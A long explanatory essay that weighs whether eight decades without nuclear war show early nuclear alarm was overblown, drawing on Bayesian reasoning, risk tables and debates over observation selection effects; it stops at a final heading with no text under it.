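# Is humanity's survival evidence that early nuclear fears were overblown?

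## What did the early nuclear alarm claim, and what has happened since?

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also fuses light ones, and its explosion can be hundreds of times larger. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb by 1949, and by the mid-1950s both countries were building hydrogen bombs.

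From 1945 onwards, many scientists, officials and writers warned that nuclear weapons would soon bring a general war, and some warned that the war might leave nobody alive. Because no such war has happened, some people conclude that the fears were overblown. Others answer that humanity has been lucky, or that its survival proves very little, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Judging between these views requires knowing what the pessimists predicted, and they made several different predictions.

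### Four claims

Between 1945 and 1963, people who feared nuclear weapons made at least four claims:

- nuclear war was likely within years;
- nuclear war was close to certain in the long run, unless world politics changed;
- a nuclear war would destroy civilisation;
- a nuclear war would end the human species.

Somebody could believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone and also that it was never likely to happen, or the reverse. (A wartime worry that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere was a question of physics, and had nothing to do with whether states would fight.)

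In 1960 the English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, as the political scientist John Mueller (2018) reports in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. Snow was forecasting explosions, which might come from an accident as well as from a war. His forecast was also conditional, though Mueller's one-line version leaves the condition out. In the speech itself, "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", Snow said the explosions were certain if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race sped up and more countries joined in. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, also recounts that before China had the bomb, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency expected a Chinese bomb to make nuclear war "almost inevitable". China tested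 one in 1964, which met the condition, but the forecast had no deadline.

The long-run claim comes mainly from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he wrote that as long as separate nations or blocs command their own armed forces, it is "almost certain that sooner or later there will be war". He thought that only a single world authority with a monopoly of the major weapons could remove the danger. He set no date, and he allowed that luck and various expedients might carry people through periods of great danger. He said he was not asking merely about the next ten years, or even the next hundred, so 81 years without nuclear war do not contradict his claim.

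Ten years earlier Russell had been less careful. In a 1951 passage that Mueller quotes, he predicted one of three outcomes by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000. Russell did allow for an exception, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", and a defender could say that a stable balance of terror was one. But Winston Churchill had more or less predicted such a balance by 1955, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

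Russell was not alone in thinking that war would become likely over time. The American strategist Herman Kahn, whom Mueller also quotes, thought it "most unlikely" that humanity could get through several decades of an uncontrolled arms race. It is debatable whether the race that followed was "uncontrolled" in Kahn's sense. John Strachey, a British member of Parliament, took up Kahn's view in a talk at the California Institute of Technology on 25 January 1961. Strachey accepted that good deterrence could lower the chance of war in any given year, but thought it could only delay war.

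In the same talk, *The British Attitude to Deterrence*, Strachey (1961) held that nuclear war was "incompatible with the continuance of human civilization". He thought this was true even if some people survived, and he accepted calculations from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that enough shelters would keep some people alive in some places. He also argued that most societies that have perished went under from repeated disasters, and that nothing in the way the world was organised gave any reason to expect only one nuclear war. Showing that one such war would leave functioning societies behind therefore does not fully answer his argument.

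*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, is the standard text for the claim that nuclear war could cause human extinction. It reported that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories feared fallout. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, exploding near the ground or under water, would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would fall as dust or rain over a very wide area. Such dust had already poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat after the American test at Bikini.

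The signatories claimed that extinction was a real possibility if a big enough war happened. They wrote that no one knew how widely the particles might spread, and that none of the experts would call the worst results certain. They thought any future world war would certainly be nuclear, but they gave no odds on a war starting.

By 1961 Russell was distinguishing between a war that would kill everyone and one that would leave some people alive to record it, which people often confused. He thought it "not wholly improbable" that a war in the near future would leave scattered survivors with none of the apparatus of civilisation, spending most of their time looking for food. He considered whether neutral countries might keep civilisation going (China if the wind blew from the east, South Africa and Australia if it blew the other way) and judged this possible but unlikely. As a means of exterminating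 everyone, he pointed to weapons that would have to be built for the purpose, such as a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt casing. The chemist Linus Pauling had estimated that six billion dollars, a twentieth of the world's annual arms spending, would buy enough of these to kill every person on earth.

### The record

The two bombs dropped in August 1945 are still the only nuclear weapons used in war, though governments have exploded many others in tests. Mueller lists other disasters that people expected over the decades, including surprise attack, accidental war and nuclear terrorism, and none of those has happened either.

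Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having them. In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) put the fall in the world's stockpiles at 85 percent, but thousands of warheads remain. Whatever danger there was in 1961 has changed in size and form but has not ended, so the period for judging the forecasts has not ended either, except where the forecaster named a date.

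Assessments of this record differ widely. *Scorpions in a Bottle*, published in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* in April 1961, judged that those who took dark views in 1945 had "turned out to be right", because the thermonuclear arms race they predicted had happened, although there had been no nuclear war. Seventy years after the Manifesto, an anniversary piece by the Union of Concerned Scientists, also titled *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, called the document "alarmingly relevant". Mueller looks at the same decades and finds that experience has not borne the fears out.

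### How much a fact can count

Some of this disagreement is about how much a fact such as "no nuclear war since 1945" should change anyone's opinion. A household example illustrates the standard way to work that out.

Suppose that a tenant moves into an old flat and wonders whether it has mice. About half the flats in the building have them, so the tenant starts by putting the chance at 50 percent. This is the *prior*: how probable one judges a claim to be before taking a piece of evidence into account. The tenant sets a trap and finds it empty in the morning. In a flat with mice, a trap like this stays empty on six nights out of ten. In a flat without mice it always stays empty. The empty trap is therefore 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as probable if there are no mice. That number is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. It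 measures how strongly the evidence favours the first hypothesis. The *posterior* is how probable one judges the claim to be afterwards, and the rule for getting there is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The tenant began at even odds, 1 to 1. Multiplying by 5/3 (1 ÷ 0.6) gives odds of 5 to 3 that the flat has no mice, so the probability of mice drops from 50 percent to about 38 percent.

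A neighbour who has heard scratching in the walls might start out 90 percent sure that there are mice. The same empty trap, with the same likelihood ratio, would lower that only to about 84 percent. Neither the tenant nor the neighbour has made a mistake, because they give the evidence the same weight and differ only in how sure they were beforehand. If the tenant had forgotten to bait the trap, no mouse would go near it, so an empty trap would be equally likely with or without mice. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and nobody should change their mind.

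Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are almost no evidence about what such a war would do. The absence of a war is about as probable whether it would have ended civilisation or merely ruined several countries, although leaders who expected the worst may have tried harder to avoid it. Testing claims about the effects takes other evidence, and Mueller turns to physics. A one-megaton bomb has a hundred times the explosive yield of a ten-kiloton one, but when both explode in the air, its radius of destruction is only about six times as great. Bombs that explode high up also produce far less fallout than bombs that explode at ground level. This is a fair objection to people who talked as if every bomb would depopulate a continent. It is a weaker objection to the Manifesto, whose signatories were worried about many very large bombs exploding near the ground or under water.

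The record does help us judge the claims about whether war would *happen*. A decade without war is more probable if the danger was small than if it was large, and it counts most heavily against the claim that war within the decade was certain.

### Cases that drop out of view

Limits on what the record can contain make it harder to interpret. *Survivorship bias* is the error of treating cases that came through a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. For example, a street of two-hundred-year-old houses makes the builders of that time look very good, because their worst houses have since collapsed or been replaced. With houses, a historian can correct this impression by finding the missing ones on old maps.

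An *observation selection effect* occurs when people can see only evidence that is compatible with their being there to see it. An extinction-level war would leave no historians, so anyone who consults the record of the nuclear age will find no such war in it.

### Two different statements

The fact that the war did not come does not mean the alarm was unwarranted, because that depends on what people had reason to fear at the time. Similarly, a passenger who refuses a lift from a drunk driver has not made a mistake even if the car gets home safely.

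Mueller argues that either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated. Pinker makes the argument more carefully. He concedes that when someone calls an event probable and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't refute them. But Mueller has collected more than seventy such failed predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades, and Pinker takes their number as a sign that forecasters are biased toward scaring people.

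That is a better argument than pointing to Snow's missed deadline, but the number seventy makes it look stronger than it is, because all of these forecasts were about a single history. If the world was lucky in the 1960s, every forecast of disaster in that decade failed for the same reason. The spread of deadlines only partly solves this problem. The collection also contains only alarms, so it doesn't show how many people at the time expected things to stay quiet. Mueller addresses this by citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis for the view that in 1950 no American official could imagine a future without a world war. If Gaddis is right, pessimism was the normal opinion in Washington, and Mueller did not have to search for it.

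Even proof that forecasters were biased would not establish how large the danger was. A forecaster who called war certain when the true chance was one in three would have badly overstated the odds but still had good reason to be frightened.

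## How much do eighty-one years without nuclear war say about the yearly risk?

The *yearly risk* is the chance that a nuclear war begins in a given year. We can start by assuming that it has been the same, p, in every year since August 1945. The chance of one year without nuclear war is then 1 − p, of two in a row (1 − p)², and of 81 in a row (1 − p)^81. This standard calculation leaves out the objection that survivors could not have seen any other outcome.

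| Yearly risk | Chance of 18 quiet years (1945–1963) | Chance of 81 quiet years (1945–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.000001% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 70% | 19% |
| 1% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 92% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are about 2,250 times as probable at a yearly risk of 1 percent as at 10 percent, which is very strong evidence for the lower figure over the higher one. Someone who started out 99 percent sure that the risk was 10 percent a year, with 1 percent as the only alternative, should end up about 96 percent sure that it was 1 percent.

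The record is much less help in choosing between a yearly risk of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the smaller figure, so a person who initially thought the two equally likely would end up about two-thirds sure of the smaller one. Even if nuclear war had been impossible all along, the record would be only 2.3 times as likely as at 1 percent. Yet the difference matters in practice. Over an eighty-year life, the chance of seeing a nuclear war begin is 55 percent at 1 percent a year and about 8 percent at 0.1 percent a year.

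If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 53 percent chance of going 63 years without one. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman described a common belief that deterrence had prevented a world war for 63 years, "so let's not mess with success".

So survival sets an upper limit on the plausible yearly risk but no lower limit. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin and puts the upper limit at about 10 percent, which is higher than the record requires. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that 66 years without a general conventional war were consistent with any yearly risk of such a war from zero to 4.4 percent. At a higher risk, 66 years without one would happen less than one time in twenty. The same test applied to 81 years without nuclear war gives an upper limit of 3.6 percent. Some forecasters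 in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute used a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without a war. For 81 years, it gives 3.7 percent.

Most of the current disagreement is about risks below that ceiling. The online essay *Time to nuclear Armageddon* reports earlier estimates for the coming year ranging from one in a million to 7 percent, including 0.7 percent from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting group. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are strong evidence against 7 percent. But they favour one in a million over 0.7 percent by less than 2 to 1, even though 0.7 percent is seven thousand times as large.

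Recent forecasts are just as hard to separate using the survival record. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts) how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answers were 5 percent from experts and 1 percent from superforecasters, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Over about 21 years, that is roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. Eighty-one years without such a catastrophe would be only about 1.2 times as likely at the superforecasters' rate as at the experts' rate.

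### How sure people were beforehand

Each yearly risk in the table is a separate hypothesis, but nobody in 1945 had grounds for believing the risk was exactly 10 percent or exactly 1 percent. A sensible prior spreads probability over a range of values, and how much the record should change someone's estimate depends on how wide that range is.

A beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to write down such a spread. One can read it as an imaginary record of *a* years with war and *b* years without. The best guess at the yearly risk is the distribution's average, *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each real year with war adds 1 to *a*, and each real year without war adds 1 to *b*.

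Suppose a pessimist starts with the prior Beta(1, 9), which is like having watched ten years and seen one war. Their best guess for the yearly risk is 10 percent. After 81 years without nuclear war, the distribution is Beta(1, 90), and the best guess has fallen to 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. A calmer person with the prior Beta(1, 99) starts at 1 percent and ends at 1/181, or about 0.55 percent. The gap between their estimates shrinks from a factor of ten to about a factor of two.

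A stubborn pessimist might start with a Beta(100, 900) prior. The initial estimate of the yearly risk is again 10 percent, but it now has the weight of 1,000 imagined years of data, so 81 years without nuclear war lower it only to 9.3 percent.

The width of the prior also changes how surprising survival is. If the yearly risk was fixed at 10 percent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war was 0.02 percent. For the pessimist with Beta(1, 9), that chance was 10 percent, because the prior gave some probability to the risk being small. The ratio of 2,250 to 1 is therefore much weaker evidence against someone who offered 10 percent as a rough guess than against a fixed risk of 10 percent. That person should have lowered their estimate a lot by now, but had no reason to be astonished.

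The blog post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about the future. A fixed risk of 5 percent a year gives a 0.6 percent chance of a hundred years without nuclear war, but the chance is 17 percent if 5 percent is only a best guess, to be revised as years pass without one.

*Datasets that change the odds you exist*, by the blogger Dynomight (2024), is the clearest popular treatment of this question. It begins in October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose you think the crisis had a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, and that each year has a 4 percent chance of bringing a crisis as bad. That makes the yearly risk of nuclear war 1 percent. If 62 years then pass without one, should you lower your estimate?

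Dynomight answers with a thought experiment about two dinner parties. At the first, the host brings out a box of revolvers, half of them empty and half with bullets in all six chambers. The guest picks one at random, holds it to their head and pulls the trigger. If the guest survives, the host offers to sell them a $100 bill for $60, but will hand it over only if the gun is empty. The guest should accept, because a gun that did not fire must be empty, which makes the $40 profit certain.

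At the second dinner, every revolver has three bullets and three empty chambers. The guest again pulls the trigger and survives. This time the host will check a random chamber and pay the $100 only if it is empty. The guest should now refuse the bet, because the chance of an empty chamber is still one half and the bet loses $10 on average.

Before the trigger was pulled, the chance of a shot was one half at both dinners, but the guests knew different amounts about the gun. At the first dinner, the guest started out not knowing which kind of gun it was, and could tell after one quiet click. At the second, the guest already knew exactly what the gun was like, so they learned nothing from a click. Dynomight adds that the threat of death is a distraction, because the right bets would be the same if guests fired into the ground and just went home after a shot.

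Dynomight gives two priors for the yearly risk of nuclear war, both averaging 1 percent. After 62 years without one, the broad prior's average falls to 0.637 percent and the narrow prior's to 0.986 percent. The narrow prior seems hard to justify. A beta prior that moved so little would be equivalent to about 4,400 years of earlier observations, compared with about 110 for the broad one, and nobody has observed nuclear-armed states for either length of time. Dynomight also prefers a broad prior, because geopolitics is far too complicated for anyone to be sure of a figure.

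The essay concludes that 62 years without nuclear war justify only a small adjustment, whereas another thousand would be strong evidence that the risk is low. That is fair for someone who starts with an estimate of 1 percent yearly risk, but someone who starts at 10 percent with an open mind should lower their estimate by almost nine-tenths. Most of the early alarmists started with high estimates.

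Dynomight also answers the objection that the data should be thrown out because only survivors can collect them. Suppose one bag holds nine blue marbles and one red, and another holds one blue and nine red. You pick a bag, draw a blue marble, and conclude that you probably have the mostly blue bag. That conclusion is just as good if you would have been sent home after drawing a red marble, before anyone asked which bag you had. The essay ends with a friend who juggles chainsaws unharmed for a few months and declares the hobby safe. The friend is wrong only because there were strong reasons beforehand to think it dangerous, and a few months without injury are too little evidence to outweigh them.

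### Where the count should start

The starting date depends on the event being counted. For any further use of nuclear weapons in war, the count runs from August 1945, because the United States could have used its atomic bombs again. For a war between two nuclear-armed states, the count cannot start before 1949, because only the United States had atomic bombs until the Soviet test that year. That leaves 77 years. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which leaves 71.

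Over the whole period, the choice of starting year hardly matters. The record favours a yearly risk of 1 percent over 10 percent by about 2,250 to 1 counting from 1945, 1,540 to 1 from 1949 and 870 to 1 from 1955. Any of these ratios is enough to reject a constant 10 percent risk. The record also favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent, by about 2 to 1 from any of the three years.

Whether to count 1945 is a harder choice. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters counted no relevant events in 77 years, and others counted one or two, for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. For the pessimist with Beta(1, 9), counting 1945 as a year of nuclear war doubles the final estimate, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

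There are good reasons to leave the 1945 bombings out of the estimate. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the bomb was invented during World War II, which cannot happen again, and that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Hiroshima shows that a government at war was willing to use the weapon under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about how often governments will use it when their enemies can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

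### The forecasts of 1945 to 1963

Two of the four early claims were about whether war would come. The looser one, that war was likely within years, can't be tested without a number. Suppose it meant an even chance of nuclear war in any ten-year period, or a yearly risk of 6.7 percent. By 1963, when the partial test ban was signed, 18 years had passed without nuclear war. The chance of that was 29 percent if the yearly risk was 6.7 percent, and 83 percent if it was 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 3 to 1 in favor of the lower risk. A reasonable person could have held the early view in 1945 and still held a slightly weaker version of it in 1963.

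Stronger versions were already hard to defend. A 90 percent chance of nuclear war per decade is about 21 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of 18 years without one was 1.6 percent. Any forecast that war was literally certain within ten years was refuted once a decade passed without it, whatever the forecast's prior probability, because it gave the actual outcome no chance. C. P. Snow's forecast was conditional, so this does not refute it.

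These calculations count less against the pessimists if they start from a later year. At a risk of 10 percent a year, the chance of reaching 1963 without a nuclear war was 15 percent counting from 1945, 23 percent from 1949 and 43 percent from 1955. By the end of that period, most people feared a standoff between two large arsenals, which had hardly been tested when the pessimists wrote.

Herman Kahn made a longer-range forecast, about several decades of arms race, so there has been more time for it to prove wrong. If his "most unlikely" means a one in ten chance of getting through thirty years without nuclear war, the yearly risk is 7.4 percent, and at that rate the 65 years since 1961 had less than a 1 percent chance of passing without one. A defender of Kahn has to argue that the arms race was brought under control or became less dangerous for some other reason.

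Eighty-one years without nuclear war are almost no evidence against Bertrand Russell's claim that war was almost certain "sooner or later". Any constant yearly risk above zero makes war almost certain if one waits long enough, and the record cannot show that the risk is zero. Baum and colleagues tabulate how a constant yearly risk accumulates. A risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in a century, while a risk of 0.1 percent takes a thousand years to reach the same figure.

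### A danger that rose and fell

Nobody who has studied the subject thinks the yearly risk was constant. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk over 66 years, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. He assumes a constant risk anyway, because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. That assumption is reasonable for thinking about the future but not for judging people who were writing about the 1950s.

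If the yearly risk was 10 percent until 1963 and has been 0.1 percent since, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 14 percent. A constant 1 percent risk still fits the record better, but only by about 3 to 1, compared with 2,250 to 1 against a constant 10 percent. Most of that larger ratio comes from the 63 years after 1963. It is evidence against a 1950 forecast that the risk would stay at 10 percent a year into the next century, and few early forecasters committed themselves to that.

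The later years are still some evidence about the earlier ones. If whatever kept the peace after 1963 (fear of retaliation, say) was already at work in 1950, the long quiet stretch afterwards is a reason to think the earlier years were safer than they looked. How strong a reason depends on how much had changed in between, and we can't determine that from the arithmetic.

Official American estimates fell over time. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) lists estimates of the yearly risk of 10 percent from RAND in 1953, 0.5 to 2 percent from the 1960s and 1970, and 0.1 percent or less from the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1983. If the risk had been 10 percent a year for ten years from 1953, then 1 percent for twenty years and 0.1 percent for the 43 since, the chance of no nuclear war would have been 27 percent. So the absence of nuclear war since 1953 would be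 unremarkable even if the 10 percent estimate was right for its time.

This does not show that the danger followed that path. The officials of 1983 knew that there had been no war since 1953, and part of the fall in their estimates may reflect that. Using those estimates as separate evidence that the risk declined would count the quiet years twice. Lundgren also assumes that all the danger of a general conventional war since 1945 fell in the 44 years of the Cold War and none in the 22 years after it. The absence of such a war would fit an even spread of the danger about as well.

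A falling yearly risk also changes the long-run chance of war. Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 model in which the probability of nuclear war falls every year. As an illustration, suppose the yearly risk was 5 percent in 1945 and has halved every ten years since. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is then 47 percent, close to the 44 percent for a constant 1 percent risk. But if the halving continues, the chance of a nuclear war at any time after 2026 is only about 0.3 percent, whereas at a constant 1 percent a war is almost certain eventually.

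The record fits both of these histories almost equally well, and Russell's claim is true of only one of them. James Scouras, who edited a 2021 collection on the risk of nuclear war, distrusts any projection of that risk beyond a decade or so because the world changes too fast. Those changes can raise the risk. Baum and colleagues cite experts who believed that the crisis in Ukraine increased the danger of war between NATO and Russia from 2013 to 2015, and a low average risk over the preceding decades would not have predicted that increase.

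## Does it matter that nobody could have observed extinction?

The calculations so far assume that the years since 1945, which passed without nuclear war, could have turned out differently. Some people object that our survival is no evidence of how great the danger was, because we could not have observed our own extinction. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would now be asking how dangerous the Cold War was. Anyone who does ask will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was small or enormous.

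A test that can give only one result provides no evidence. Writers on existential risk were still arguing in late 2025 that humanity's survival is such a test, because nobody could have observed extinction. If they are right, the world would look the same to us whether the odds of survival had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

The objection applies most clearly to an extinction-level war, since a survivable war would leave people to record it. To consider the objection in its strongest form, we can assume for now that any nuclear war would have killed everyone.

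### Two different probabilities

In *Anthropics made easy?* (2018), the researcher Stuart Armstrong says that our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He put this to seven people at or around an effective altruism conference as a true-or-false question, and five got it wrong. He had only recently worked out the answer himself.

He thinks a true sentence leads people astray: if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, no matter how dangerous the Cold War was. In symbols:

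P(survival | conversation, safe) = P(survival | conversation, dangerous) = 1

But that is the probability of survival, given that people are around to talk. The question was how probable it is that the Cold War was safe, given survival. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation for the mousetrap, gives:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) ÷ P(survival)

By definition, survival was more probable if the Cold War was safe than it was overall. Observing survival therefore multiplies the prior probability that the Cold War was safe by a number greater than 1, raising it.

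Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Cold War was safe, with a 95 percent chance of survival, or dangerous, with a 50 percent chance. The overall chance of survival is then 72.5 percent. Learning that humanity survived should raise this person's estimate that the Cold War was safe from 50 percent to about 66 percent. That still leaves about a one in three chance that it was dangerous, and Armstrong stresses that surviving does not prove there was little to fear.

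In the comments, Said Achmiz objected that the calculation should have used our observation that we survived, rather than survival itself. Achmiz argued that because nobody can observe that they have *not* survived, this observation had a probability of 1 under either hypothesis and should not change the prior.

Armstrong replied that the alternative to "we observe that we survived" is "we do not observe that we survived", which includes the possible case in which nobody observes anything. He also gave a version in which nobody dies. Suppose a nuclear war would have turned everyone into mutants. Ordinary humans could then never observe that there had been a war, because only mutants would be around to see it. By Achmiz's reasoning, ordinary humans who saw a peaceful world would learn nothing about how likely the war had been. Yet there would have been observers either way, so the problem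 can't be specific to death.

A related objection is that we already know we survived, so we cannot update on it again. Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that the first update still counts. Suppose Bob was alive in 1950 and would live through the Cold War unless a nuclear war killed him. In 1950 his survival was uncertain, so learning later that he survived should change his mind about the danger. Once he has taken that into account, hearing it again changes nothing, as with any other fact.

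The same puzzle comes up with evidence unrelated to survival. In *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012), the philosopher Matthew Kotzen imagines knowing that Mary has won the lottery three times in a row. We are now certain that she won, but three wins are still far more probable if somebody rigged the lottery for her than if it was fair. The weight of the evidence depends on how probable each hypothesis made the event, even once we are certain that it happened.

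The commenter who described Bob also gave a version of the problem without death, a game show whose losers go home. As with the revolver games, the odds are the same as if the losers had died.

Achmiz also tried to make the point with a bet. Bob could safely promise to pay an absurd sum if he ever observes that he has *not* survived the Cold War, because he will never have to pay. This shows that survival is a bad thing to bet on, but survivors can still bet on how dangerous the Cold War was. Armstrong suggested betting on whether new evidence will show that the Cuban missile crisis was more or less dangerous than people had thought.

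### Explaining the peace

Some of the objection's appeal comes from mistaking it for an explanation of why there was no nuclear war. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* (2014), a post on a discussion site, starts from a Facebook thread in which someone asked why there wasn't one. The most popular explanation in the thread was that "anthropically" (allowing for the fact that we are here to ask) we were much more likely to find ourselves in a world without a full-scale nuclear war.

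The post compares asking why there was no nuclear war with asking why King George VI had only five siblings. You know that he had five, so nobody with exactly your knowledge could exist in a world where he had six. If your existence explains why there was no nuclear war, then your existence and knowledge together explain why he had five siblings, and everything else you know. Someone who asks why there was no war wants to know whether it was luck or some cause they have overlooked, and pointing out that the dead can't ask questions doesn't tell them which.

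One commenter answered that a nuclear war, unlike an extra prince, changes how many people are around to ask questions. That difference is real and may affect how we should weigh our survival as evidence, but it doesn't explain what kept the peace.

### The net and the firing squad

Philosophers have had much the same argument about the universe. The constants of physics seem to lie in a narrow range that allows life, and some people take this as evidence of a designer. Others reply that we could not have observed anything else. Both sides use simpler cases to test their reasoning.

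The astronomer Arthur Eddington came up with a relevant analogy in 1939. In Kotzen's retelling, someone wants to know whether the fish in a pond are mostly large or mostly small. They use a net that catches one fish at a time, and it brings up a large one. But the holes in the net are too big to hold a small fish, so the net would have brought up a large fish whichever size was more common. The catch is therefore no evidence about whether most of the fish are large or small.

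In 1989 the philosopher John Leslie introduced a case that suggests the opposite. A prisoner stands before a firing squad, knowing that the shooters will either miss on purpose or fire at random in the prisoner's general direction. The prisoner survives. Most people would say the prisoner now has some reason to think the shooters meant to miss.

The philosopher Elliott Sober disagreed. He argued that the prisoner is in the same position as the person with the net, because the prisoner could only have observed survival. Sober treated "I am here to make observations" as background information, to be assumed before comparing the hypotheses. Given that assumption, the prisoner was certain to observe survival whatever the shooters intended, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The objection about the Cold War rests on the same reasoning.

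Jonathan Weisberg (2005), in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning*, replied that Sober had confused what belongs in the background. As Kotzen describes Weisberg's position, only conditional statements about what one could not have observed belong there. The prisoner may take for granted "if I had died, I would not have observed it", because that is true whatever the shooters intended. But "I am alive" is the outcome of the shooting, so the prisoner can't take it for granted while asking what that outcome shows. With only the conditional statement in the background, survival is still less probable if the shooters fired at random.

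The same distinction applies to the Cold War. If everyone had died, nobody would be here to notice, but the chance of surviving a dangerous Cold War in the earlier example is still 50 percent. It is 100 percent only if we assume that people survived.

Kotzen thinks it is a mistake to look for the right place to draw this line. If everything about how someone made an observation belongs in the background, then so does the fact that the net came up with a large fish in it. Once we assume that, no catch from any net could ever be evidence about the pond. George VI's siblings raised the same problem. Kotzen's solution is to treat facts about the observer or the method as more evidence. If E is what someone observed, I is a fact about how they came to observe it and H is a hypothesis, the quantity to compare across hypotheses is:

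P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H)

Sober's approach uses only the first term on the right. That works for Eddington's net because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, so the second term is the same for both ponds and cancels out. The approach fails for the firing squad because the prisoner is more likely to survive if the shooters meant to miss.

Kotzen adds a research assistant to the fishing story to show that this isn't specific to death. The assistant knows what is in the pond and wants the catch to come from the majority, so the assistant brings a net with large holes if most of the fish are large and one with small holes if most are small. A net with large holes is then evidence that most of the fish are large, even before anyone uses it.

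| Case | Fact about the observer or method | Does its probability depend on the hypothesis? | Is there evidence between the hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddington's net | The holes are too big to hold small fish | No | No |
| The assistant's net | The holes are too big to hold small fish | Yes, the assistant brings this net only if most fish are large | Yes |
| Firing squad | The prisoner is alive to look | Yes, this is more probable if the shooters meant to miss | Yes |
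| Cold War | People are alive to discuss it | Yes, this is more probable if the danger was small | Yes |

With the earlier numbers, Kotzen's formula gives 1 × 0.95 for a safe Cold War and 1 × 0.5 for a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.9, the same as in Armstrong's calculation.

Sober's approach also implies that a bystander who watches the prisoner survive can justifiably conclude that the shooters probably meant to miss, while the prisoner, who knows the same facts, cannot. The bystander can draw this conclusion because nothing guaranteed that he would see a living prisoner. Kotzen counts this implication against the approach, and it is hard to see why two people who agree on everything that happened should draw different conclusions from it.

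The prisoner was alive before the shots, whereas many people who now ask about the Cold War were born after the Cuban missile crisis. A nuclear war in 1962 would have prevented them from existing, and one might object that this makes their case different. Kotzen has an example that fits their case too. Suppose you learn that, just after fertilisation, doctors either stored the egg that became you with great care or threw it around the laboratory. Your existence is surely some reason to think they were careful, even though you were not there to worry about it.

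### If some survivors were certain to exist

The objection is stronger if there were bound to be survivors somewhere, however great the danger. Suppose a thousand planets each go through the same kind of cold war, and an alien visits one that still has people on it. The alien will find survivors whether each planet's chance of survival was 95 percent or 50 percent, so finding them is no evidence of how great the danger was. The alien's choice of planet guarantees survivors, just as the mesh of Eddington's net guarantees that no small fish are caught.

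One commenter on Armstrong's post thought we might be in a similar position. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps branching, with different outcomes in different branches, so some copies of us would have survived even a very dangerous Cold War. The commenter concluded that our survival has "exactly no implications about the danger". Armstrong replied that he was still unsure what happens in many-worlds cases.

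This version proves too much. If all that matters is that some copy of us sees an outcome, then some copy is certain to see nearly any outcome, and nothing anyone observes could count as evidence. Another commenter pointed out that a planet-sized object drifting between the stars could destroy all life on Earth, but none has done so in billions of years, and asked whether that was really no evidence that such collisions are rare. The defender of many worlds accepted that it was none, but said that we can learn about asteroids from the scarcity of large ones that hit the Earth without killing everyone.

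Even if we reject that conclusion, we still have to decide whether to think of ourselves as inhabitants of one particular planet where everyone might have died, or as a random pick from all survivors. Rules such as SSA and SIA address this question. Armstrong proposed a simple rule of his own in the second half of his post. He later marked that half as obsolete but kept the argument about the Cold War.

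### Setting fire to the air

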